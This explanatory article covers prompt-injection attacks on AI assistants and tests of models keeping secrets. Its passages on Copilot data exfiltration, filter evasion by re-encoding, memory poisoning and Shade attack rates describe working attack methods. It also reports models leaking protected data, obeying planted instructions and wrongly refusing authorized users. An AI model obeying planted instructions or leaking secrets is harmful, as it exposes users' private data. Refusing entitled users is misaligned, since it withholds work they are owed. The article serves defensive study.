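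The data then left through Copilot's page fetching, as in Reprompt, but Varonis does not describe needing to ask twice. Varonis notes that rewriting the data in another encoding helped avoid filters that look for passwords and similar patterns. This is the weakness in the table's middle column, where a check runs every time but recognizes the data in only one form. Varonis doesn't establish whether the old leak check examined these requests, so CoSnitch is better understood as a separate flaw than as a repeat of Reprompt. CoSnitch also doesn't show that the January fix failed, because Varonis reported it in December 2025, before that fix came out.

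The researchers learned about the undocumented setting from Copilot's refusals. They asked why a request could not run without the user's confirmation, then asked about the technical reasons Copilot gave. Eventually, while still explaining why this was impossible, Copilot named the setting and the protections around it. As far as the report shows, Copilot had no special access to a secret file, and models do invent technical details. But this detail was correct, and the researchers could check it by trying it. They would have learned much less from a short refusal without the explanation.

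Varonis also found that a web page could use prompt injection to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions remained through password changes and new sessions until the user found and deleted them in the memory settings, so the usual response to a hacked account would not have removed them.

Microsoft took about eight months to finish the repair. Xakep's Russian article *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) says that the first protections arrived in February 2026 and the full fix on August 18. It stresses that the flaws affected only Copilot Personal, although Varonis writes throughout about the danger to enterprises. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10 and says that Varonis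 found no evidence of abuse. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft may have told Copilot to stop explaining its protections. That would make the next flaw harder to find, but it could not have fixed this one by itself, because the link would still have worked for anyone who already knew the setting.

Researchers were still finding new ways to get data out of the business version at the end of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports on ReLeak, which Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, published on December 3, 2026. The attack used a prompt injection sent by email, which took effect without a click when Copilot processed the message during an ordinary task. The researchers got data out by three routes, all of which Microsoft has patched. One again used an image address that Bing fetched. Microsoft patched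 that route on November 15, five months after Varonis had described a very similar one in SearchLeak.

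## How the odds change with repeated attempts

In Reprompt, the secret leaked on the second request because the leak check apparently didn't examine that request. Repetition can also defeat a block that examines every request, if each request has some chance of getting through. Suppose the office assistant discloses the manager's salary in one conversation out of a hundred, and the employee keeps opening new conversations to ask.

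On each attempt the assistant refuses with a probability of 99%. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that it refuses twice in a row is 0.99 × 0.99. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.99^10, or about 90%, which leaves her a chance of about 10% of getting the salary at least once. For any probability of success p and any number of attempts k, the chance of at least one success is

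1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting the data, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 69th attempt and reaches 63% after 100. If the company makes the block ten times more reliable, cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1%, someone needs 693 attempts for an even chance. Repeating a request doesn't help against a check that gives the same answer every time, such as a file permission.

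### Weak cases and strong cases

The formula works only if p is the same for every attempt, but a published attack success rate is usually an average over many different situations. In a test with 100 scenarios, for example, the assistant might disclose the data on 10% of attempts in ten scenarios and never in the other 90. The average p is 1%, as in the salary example, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. The actual chance for a scenario picked at random is about 10%, because 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed in each of the ten weak scenarios and no number of attempts will succeed in the others.

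In such a test, each failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is one of the strong ones, so the attempts are not independent for someone who doesn't know which kind it is. Before the first attempt, the scenario has a 10% chance of being weak and the attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. After 20 failures, the chance that the scenario is weak is about 1.3%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.13%.

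When scenarios differ like this and the attacker's skill stays the same, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance of success, because some of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack has already succeeded and others to scenarios where it never will. An attacker who learns something useful from each refusal has better odds on the next attempt, which raises the chance of success relative to the formula's estimate. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers also affect its later ones. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess, and finding out how far off it is in a particular case requires measuring success at several numbers of attempts.

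### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic published measurements of this kind for Claude Opus 4.5, its model released in November 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, had collected attacks from a contest in which thousands of experts tried to break leading models. It kept those that worked on several models and ran them against Opus 4.5. Some were meant to breach confidentiality, and others to get the model to produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions.

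The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. That is fairly close to the reported rate at ten attempts but far above it at 100.

The mixture of weak and strong cases fits much better. Suppose 63% of the cases can break and the other 37% can't. For the average success rate at one attempt to be 4.7%, the breakable cases must break on about 7.5% of attempts. The overall success rate after ten attempts would then be 34%, very close to the published 33.6%. This makes it likely that a large share of the cases were much harder to break than average, but the share may not be exactly 37%, because other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well.

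Anthropic's tests of the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, whereas it would have been practically 100% if the attempts were independent. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In a restricted coding setting, the same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts, so an average over the two settings would misrepresent both.

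### What the current benchmark measures

By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the older attacks, because Claude models did so well on them that the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. Anthropic now uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which draws on public competitions. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition behind it, in which participants wrote prompt injections and tried to get the models to obey them. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and of two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the companies whose models the benchmark compares therefore took part in the work behind it.

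Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks published on September 1, used a version with 37 scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools, and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competition entries and selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models.

A success in this benchmark means that the model obeyed an instruction planted by an outsider, which might be to send private data somewhere, delete files, compromise a system or make a payment. The results therefore don't measure how likely an assistant is to leak a salary. They apply even less to an employee who asks for the salary herself, since she is the user and doesn't need to hide her request in a document.

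Fable 5.1 gave way in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came from scenarios in which it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. VentureBeat noted in its coverage of an earlier Claude model that other developers don't separate their results by type of task, which makes it hard to see where their models fail.

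The table applies the formula to several of these results. The figures marked July come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and are based on a smaller version of the benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

| Model and version of the benchmark | Published rate, 1 attempt | Formula's prediction, 15 attempts | Published rate, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
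| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula overstates every result, most of all for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, which suggests that Sol's failures were concentrated in some of the scenarios. The last row is less informative than it looks because rounding matters a lot at such low rates. Only five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07%. If Anthropic rounded that figure to 0.1%, the formula applied to the unrounded figure predicts 1.0% after fifteen attempts, which matches the published result. But even if all five successes had come from a single scenario, the rate after fifteen attempts would have been about 0.9%, so five successes are too few to show whether the attempts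 were independent.

Opus 5 appears twice because its rate after fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Between the tests, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the September test also sent some requests to an older model. An attack success rate depends on the attacks used as well as the model, so comparing rates across versions of a test can mislead. Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection but tested other companies' models as the public gets them, with whatever safeguards those include. If anything, this probably put Claude at a disadvantage.

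Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) says that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 resisted Gray Swan's attacks less well than the larger 5.5 models, again mostly when operating a computer through the screen.

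### Two hundred attempts by a trained attacker

A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Gray Swan therefore also sells Shade, a program that simulates an attacker and improves through practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without further training against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each scenario.

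Anthropic reports two attack success rates from these tests, the share of all 8,000 attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts did. It ran the tests with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it.

| Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
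|---|---|---|
| First Shade attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| First Shade attacker, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against it, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios. How much the probes help depends on how many attempts an attacker has. For example, cutting the success rate from one in two to one in eight makes a great deal of difference if the attacker has only one attempt, but little if the attacker has 200.

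The first attacker's success also varied widely between scenarios. If every attempt had succeeded with the average probability of 9.26%, the chance of a scenario surviving 200 attempts would have been about four in a billion, but nine of the 40 survived. The variation was even clearer in the July tests of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, where 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have been broken.

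Anthropic could do more with a result like that than with the average. If an attack works 15 times out of 200 in one scenario, its engineers can examine that scenario, and fixing it would bring the measured rate to zero. If a developer publishes only an average, its customers can't tell whether they have a small risk everywhere or a large one in a particular task.

### When a blocked request goes to an older model

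The coding results depend heavily on what Anthropic's product does after it blocks a request. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for requests about hacking and dangerous biology. When one of them blocks a request, the product usually has an earlier model answer it instead of sending the user a refusal. For hacking requests, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. The idea is that a less capable model can safely handle requests that Anthropic doesn't want its strongest model to answer.

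Opus 4.8 is much easier to trick with planted instructions than Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from that group. By that count, nearly nine in ten of the requests that reached Opus 4.8 led to a success, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. In the first attacker's test, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the valid responses, and the attack succeeded in 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in that test without a failure.

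Earlier results suggest that the older model was responsible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers. In July, the first Shade attacker succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5. In September, when Opus 4.8 served 99% of Fable 5's valid responses, the rate against Fable 5 was 9.70%. The tests were weeks apart and Anthropic changed some settings between them, but a more than twentyfold difference is hard to explain without the older model.

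Fable 5.1 can also be tricked. In the Gray Swan benchmark, it gave way four times in the 5,471 runs it handled itself, a rate of 0.07%. Those runs were probably the milder attacks, because the classifier sent the requests that looked most like hacking, 23% of runs, to the older Opus 4.8. The rate for the transferred runs was 0.06%, so the transfer made no visible difference there. The danger seems to arise when many attacks look like hacking and the older model is also bad at resisting them.

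Anthropic built the classifiers to keep people from misusing a powerful model, and they seem to have worked. But the user whose request contains a planted instruction is innocent, and the transfer moved that user's task, along with any private data it involved, to the model least able to protect it. Refusing the request would have stopped both the attack and the user's work. Another option would be to run the probes more strictly on every request that changes models. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

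Fewer transfers would also help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The change should expose fewer users to the older model, but it would not help those whose requests are still transferred.

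### Browser tasks with every safeguard on

Anthropic's own test of browser tasks had a much better result. The company built 110 web environments containing attacks that had worked on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and gave the attacker ten attempts at each. Fable 5.1 ran inside Claude Cowork, a product that carries out tasks for the user. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, in ten of the environments. The older models were again the main weakness. They handled about 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes.

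With "auto mode" on, no attempt succeeded in any of the 110 environments. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that checks each action before the model takes it and blocks dangerous ones. If a web page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the probes might flag it when the page arrives, and if they miss it, the second classifier can still stop the email. If each safeguard independently missed one attack in twenty, only one in 400 would get past both. If they missed the same attacks, one in twenty would still get through.

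The zero for browser tasks doesn't rule out a low success rate. If one attempt in a thousand really succeeded, 1,100 independent attempts would still all fail about a third of the time. The attacker also had only ten attempts per environment, compared with 200 in the coding tests, so the browser result may understate the danger from an attacker who makes many more. The coding tests left out the action classifier used in auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Attacks succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with probes on, but that result probably overstates the danger to a programmer who keeps the default.

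### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic calls the Shade tests "deliberately permissive." Gray Swan's attacker practiced on the scenarios it later faced and had many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its assistant, and every additional attempt raises the chance that somebody notices.

This argument works well for an attacker who has to keep trying against one company. It is weaker for prompt injection by email because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes, and no victim sees more than one attempt. At a success rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of the thousand assistants obeys. The true figure could be lower, because the benchmark uses attacks already known to be strong and leaves out the probes. The attempts also wouldn't be independent, since a message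 that fails on one inbox will probably fail on most others with the same assistant. For the same reason, a message that works may work on many of them at once. However, a mail provider can spot a thousand identical emails fairly easily.

An employee asking the assistant for someone's salary is closer to the attacker Anthropic has in mind. Her attempts come from one account under her own name, so the company can count them.

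The simplest response is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period. With a limit of ten attempts a day, 100 attempts take ten days, but if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in that time. Rate limits help mainly by slowing programs like Shade, which need many attempts quickly, and by giving people time to react.

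Suppose a lockout stops the assistant from answering an account after three refusals, as a bank blocks a card after several wrong PINs. The employee then has at most three attempts to get the salary, and her chance of success falls from 63% to about 3%. In the mixed example, where ten scenarios in a hundred are weak, the lockout reduces the overall chance from 10% to 2.7%. But if hers is one of the weak ones, she still gets the salary 27% of the time. A lockout does little about the cases that matter most, which tend to break on the first or second attempt.

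Lockouts also work less well for assistants than for PINs, because a refusal, unlike a wrong PIN, may be the assistant's mistake. A strict lockout is therefore practical only if the assistant seldom refuses people by mistake. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless questions on sensitive topics, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. An honest user who asked 50 such questions would have a 34% chance of at least one wrongful refusal from the newer model, so a lockout after one refusal would be too strict. A lockout after three refusals would block fewer than one in a hundred of these users with the newer model, and about one in five with the older one.

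Locking an account in response to prompt injection would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to target other inboxes. It would make more sense to count the flagged messages from each sender or website and block the source once the count is high enough. When the attacker is the user, the count works only if the company can link their sessions and accounts.

Alerts have an advantage over both because they can take into account what happened after the refusals. A lockout counts only refusals, so if the assistant refuses the employee four times and answers on the fifth, a lockout set at five refusals is never triggered. An alert could instead be triggered by several refusals followed by an answer on the same subject, and security staff could then check whether that answer contained the salary. The company would need to keep the text of the conversations, which Copilot's ordinary audit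 log doesn't include. The employee would already have the figure by the time anyone read the alert, but the company would at least know that it had been disclosed.

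## Models told to keep a secret

A lockout limits how often the employee can ask, and an alert notifies the company after something goes wrong, but neither changes the chance that a particular answer contains the salary. If the salary is in the context and no safeguard checks the answer, only the model's own behavior keeps it from her. Researchers can test that behavior by giving a model a secret and a rule about it, then examining what the model writes.

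### Refusals that quote the secret

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, ran a test of this kind with trade paperwork. They work at the Korea Trade Network, and their paper proposes its own method for controlling AI agents that handle data companies share under contract. They gave the model a certificate of origin, which states where goods come from, and a policy protecting the identities of the companies involved. They then gave it 20 tasks designed to extract those identities, five times each. They tested nine configurations, each a model plus the software that runs it. Four used Claude models, four used GPT models and one used Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

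In 52 of 895 valid trials, the final answer contained a protected value. The model complied with the request in 25 of these. The other 27 were refusals that quoted the value, as if the office assistant had replied that it could not tell the employee about her manager's salary of 90,000. Lee and Lee don't explain why this happens. A likely reason is that models tend to describe what they are refusing to disclose, and the most specific way to describe a secret is to state it.

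A test that only sorted answers into refusals and compliance would have found 25 of the 52 leaks and counted the other 27 as refusals. A company's monitoring can miss leaks in the same way. A lockout that counts refusals would record those 27 as successful blocks, and an alert triggered by several refusals followed by an answer might never go off.

Anthropic describes a milder form of the problem in its system card for Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the model tended to refuse an explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Similarly, an assistant asked about a confidential salary might withhold the figure but mention that it is well above the team's average.

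### Why a clean record is not a guarantee

Three of the nine configurations never leaked, which is encouraging, but each had only about 100 of the 895 trials. Even if those trials were independent, no leaks in 100 would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. The trials were also 20 tasks repeated five times, so a model could have a serious weakness that none of the tasks tested.

In the first version of a smaller test in the same paper, five configurations kept the protected values out of their answers. Lee and Lee then found that stray information, such as the account's email address, had reached the Claude models during those trials. When they reran every configuration in a clean environment, only three had no leaks. Chance may explain part of the change, because eight of the nine configurations had 20 adversarial trials each, and a model that leaks 5% of the time would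 get through 20 trials without a leak about a third of the time.

Leak rates varied widely between models. In the rerun, Qwen3 8B leaked in 47 of 60 adversarial trials, while the other eight configurations together leaked in nine of 159. Qwen also disclosed a protected value in response to five of 60 ordinary requests, without being asked for one. Choosing a better model helps, but the protected value was in the context in every trial, so a different task or a model update could still cause a leak.

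### What a story can give away

A model can leave out a secret and still reveal something about it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin," and told them to write short stories without mentioning it or hinting at it. No story contained the secret word. The researchers then showed another copy of the same model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one had "violin" as its secret. Blind guessing would be right half the time.

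The guesser was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret was "violin," Sonnet wrote about a stringed instrument and its bow. In a harder test, the guesser had up to 20 guesses to name the word without being given options. It succeeded with 14 of 30 stories by Opus.

The evidence that every model leaks is weaker. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 42% of the time. Holtzman and West count this as a leak because anyone who reversed every guess would be right 58% of the time, but an observer would have to know in advance to reverse them. When other models read GPT-5.4's stories, Opus was right 43% of the time and DeepSeek exactly 50%, so the stories may contain little that another reader could use.

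Stories probably leak secrets because they leave many choices open, such as the setting and the main character's job. When several options are about equally good, a word in the context can determine which one the model picks. The results for short jokes fit this explanation. The guesser's accuracy on them was between 46% and 55%, about what chance would produce. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a stock joke leaves nothing for the secret to influence. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak, with the guesser reaching 72% accuracy for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek, while five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama. An office assistant with confidential plans in its context is therefore probably safer giving a one-line answer than drafting a long newsletter.

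When the researchers gave the models a stricter instruction, to avoid every theme associated with the secret word, the guesser's accuracy fell to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, far below chance. When the secret was "patience," Opus wrote about a furious man smashing furniture. Sonnet wrote about lighthouses for at least ten of the 15 secrets, but not when the secret was "lighthouse." Someone who expected this avoidance could reverse the guesses and be right most of the time.

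The stricter instruction still helps against a reader who has no idea what the secret is. With it, the guesser named the exact word for only two of 210 stories, down from 45. The instruction helps much less against someone with two possibilities in mind, such as an employee trying to find out whether the company is planning layoffs. DeepSeek was the exception, as the guesser's accuracy was close to chance under the stricter instruction.

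Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word. For Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the guesser could identify the decoy 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 percentage points, and Sonnet did not improve. These results suggest that a company could steer the leak toward something harmless, but the experiment used single words in very short prompts, where the secret made up much of the context. A real prompt contains other material that could make the secret harder to detect. The kind of secret probably matters too, because a planned merger or a shortage of cash has many associated themes, while a salary of 90,000 has few.

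### Releasing a secret only for the right password

A payroll assistant has to give secrets to the right people, which is harder than withholding them from everyone. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called PasswordEval, described in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. Four of the five researchers had ties to Gray Swan, which sells security tests. The test has 500 scenarios, each with a secret, a password, a request that includes the password and a request that doesn't. The model should release the secret only when the user gives the password, and should never disclose the password itself.

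The researchers also repeated the requests inside a fixed block of persuasive text meant to make the model ignore its rules. The table gives the results for six of the models. "Wrongly disclosed" means that the model revealed the secret or the password to someone who had not given the password. "Wrongly withheld" covers all failures when the user gave the correct password, including refusals and answers that repeated the password.

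| Model | Plain request: wrongly disclosed | Plain request: wrongly withheld | Persuasive text: wrongly disclosed | Persuasive text: wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.6% | 41.6% | 49.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.6% | 7.4% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| o3 | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 5.2% | 59.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

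The persuasive text affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in opposite ways. Gemini's rate of wrongful disclosure rose from 0% to 60%. GPT-4o still disclosed nothing without the password, but failed 62% of the users who had given it. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything resembling a known attack. If so, GPT-4o was responding more to the style of the request than to the password, which alone should have determined whether it disclosed the secret. OpenAI's o3 also disclosed nothing without the password but failed fewer of the users who had given it, so a model can protect a secret without failing so many authorized users.

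The scoring program searched only for exact copies of the secret or password, so a zero in the table doesn't rule out a paraphrase or a strong hint. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are more useful for showing how this kind of rule fails than for judging a current product.

In a longer version of the test, the user had to supply between two and ten passwords in the right order, one per message. Some users got one password slightly wrong, and the model was supposed to withhold the secret from them. The models generally got worse at this as the number of passwords grew, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did well.

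Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed anything in its answers to plain requests that didn't include the password, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. A user could therefore be correctly refused and still see the password. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses PasswordEval to score the reasoning and the final answer separately, and counts a password in either as a leak, which is a better test for any product that displays the reasoning.

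### A real need and the wrong person

Passwords make it easy to define who should get the information. In an office, that usually depends on the person's job and what they need the information for. Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a disclosure is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a shop can appropriately give a customer's home address to its delivery team after a purchase, but not to its marketing team.

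In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated such situations by having language models play two people exchanging messages. One held a bank account number, a home address or a national identity number, and the other wanted it. The table shows how often the holder shared the information in 27 conversations of each kind when Gemini 2.5 Flash played both people. In some runs the researchers gave the holder memories of being a trusting or skeptical person.

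| Situation | No added personality | Trusting holder | Skeptical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the information, and the asker has no relevant role | 0 of 27 | 14 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Nobody needs it here, but the asker handles such data in another job | 2 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Someone really needs it, but the asker is the wrong person | 16 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Someone really needs it, and the asker is the right person | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

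Holders seem to have been much more likely to share information with the wrong person when there was a real need for it. In one scenario, the billing office needed a student's bank details to send him a refund, but a fellow student asked for them. The researchers worded the need in three ways, from a plain statement to a warning that the refund could not go out otherwise, and holders gave the fellow student the number under all three. With the wrong asker, holders shared home addresses in eight of nine conversations and identity numbers in two of nine. The other three models tested shared information with the wrong person in 12 to 18 of 27 conversations.

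How the model holding the secret reasoned also affected how often it shared. By default, it considered what someone like itself would do, and it shared in two of 27 conversations where the asker had a relevant job but no reason to ask. When it instead compared the likely consequences of its options, it shared in 15. In one of these, a consultant helping a farmer plan an irrigation system brought up grant paperwork, and the farmer gave his tax number because that seemed the quickest way forward. AI office assistants may be prone to the same error because they are meant to get tasks done.

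The 27 conversations in each cell came from nine scenarios run three times each, and the scenarios differed between rows, so factors other than the need may have contributed. The models were also playing people, not working as assistants under a company's rules. But the pattern fits the SharePoint test, where a protective pretext worked best. It also appears in newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it could not verify.

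In the salary example, payroll might need to correct the manager's pay. If a colleague from marketing mentions the correction, he has given a true reason for someone to see the figure, but not for him to see it. The assistant would need to check who he is as well as whether the correction exists.

### Later in the same conversation

Sensitive details stay in a model's context after the conversation changes subject. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested whether models would still disclose them, using 1,000 conversations that opened with a user mentioning a phone number, an email address, a Social Security number or a credit card number. After up to six exchanges on unrelated subjects, the researcher asked for the detail, trying three versions of the request on each conversation: plain, with a reason and with urgency. DeepSeek-R1 gave the detail in response to at least one version in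 38.7% of conversations, GPT-OSS-120B in 47.7% and Qwen3-VL-235B in 54.6%. The unrelated exchanges did not reliably lower the rate.

Nobody had told the models to keep the details secret, so these are not failure rates in the ordinary sense. If a user asks for the phone number she gave earlier, the model should usually repeat it. The result matters when someone else takes over an open session or when a prompt injection makes the request. Maldonado Romero also found no consistent effect of pressure. Compared with the plain question, urgency lowered GPT-OSS's rate from 39.3% to 32.9% and raised Qwen's from 38.7% to 40.6%.

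The type of detail made a much bigger difference. The models gave out email addresses in 57% to 81% of responses and phone numbers in 46% to 71%, but credit card numbers in at most 4% and Social Security numbers in at most 6%. They seem to have reacted to the type of detail rather than whether the user had shared it in confidence. If so, a salary would be poorly protected, because it looks like any other amount of money.

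Models can also reveal more secrets in longer conversations when nobody is trying to extract them. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models talk on behalf of invented people, such as a patient and a psychiatrist. Each model had a file of personal facts, averaging 147 per person, and the researchers measured what share of the facts unsuitable for that conversation it disclosed. For the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking model, the rate rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to about 4.9% in six-turn ones. The rate barely changed for a larger Qwen model and stayed below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the paper's headline finding that leakage can triple comes from one small model.

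Most leaks happened early, with the rate per turn usually peaking in the first or second turn and then falling. This suggests that later turns gave the model more chances to leak but didn't wear down its resistance. Sharma and colleagues compared the opening turns of short and long conversations with the same settings and found that only about 10% of the leaked facts overlapped, so starting a new conversation may bring out different details.

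Anthropic found signs that Fable 5.1's resistance can weaken during a conversation. In multi-turn tests, a Claude model played a user who followed a script and gradually steered the conversation toward something harmful. Reviewers reported that Fable 5.1 sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn" and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive but gives no rate. The tests concerned harmful requests, but the same weakness could affect a secret, because a model that has refused a request can still comply later.

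Group conversations add people who were never supposed to see the information. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants that had private details about users in memory, in conversations with several people. All the models leaked in a substantial share of conversations. Even Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B, two of the less leaky open models, did so in more than half of cases. The same problem applies to Channel Agent in Teams.

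### What it costs to refuse more often

A developer can usually reduce leaks by making a model refuse more, but then some people with a right to the information have to go without it or find another way to get it. Suppose 1,000 people a month use a password-protected salary assistant. Of these, 990 make a plain request with the correct password, and ten use the persuasive text to try to get in without it. At the rates in the PasswordEval table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would disclose the salary or the password to six of the ten and fail about 51 of the honest users. GPT-4o would stop all ten but fail about 164 honest users. Choosing between these two depends on how much harm a leaked salary does compared with a delayed answer. o3 would also stop all ten, and it would fail about 97 honest users.

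Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show a better tradeoff. Without a system prompt, the model handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, it handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. A company would probably accept one mistaken refusal in about 300 harmless requests for that improvement. But Anthropic had sorted its test requests into harmful and harmless, and a question about someone's salary can be either, depending on who asks.

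None of the small open models in Sharma and colleagues' test was both useful and discreet. Qwen3-4B passed on about 40% of the facts a task required and 3.6% of those it should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B leaked only 0.9% but passed on just 26% of what the task required. When the models were told to share every necessary fact but nothing private, leakage rose by 39% on average, perhaps because the prompt put so much emphasis on finishing the task. Instructions that only asked the models to judge whether each disclosure was appropriate reduced leakage, with almost no loss of useful information on average. For Llama and the 8B Qwen models, however, leakage fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

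Too much suspicion also causes errors. The skeptical holders in Ebead and colleagues' simulation refused five of the 27 people who were entitled to the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part in the simulation and described the scenarios as attempts to obtain personal data, even when a university employee needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. Suspicion was partly justified, since three of the simulation's four situations involved someone who should not get the information. But a scammer and a university employee can send identical messages, and a model that sees only the message will treat one of them wrongly.

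## Personal details learned in training

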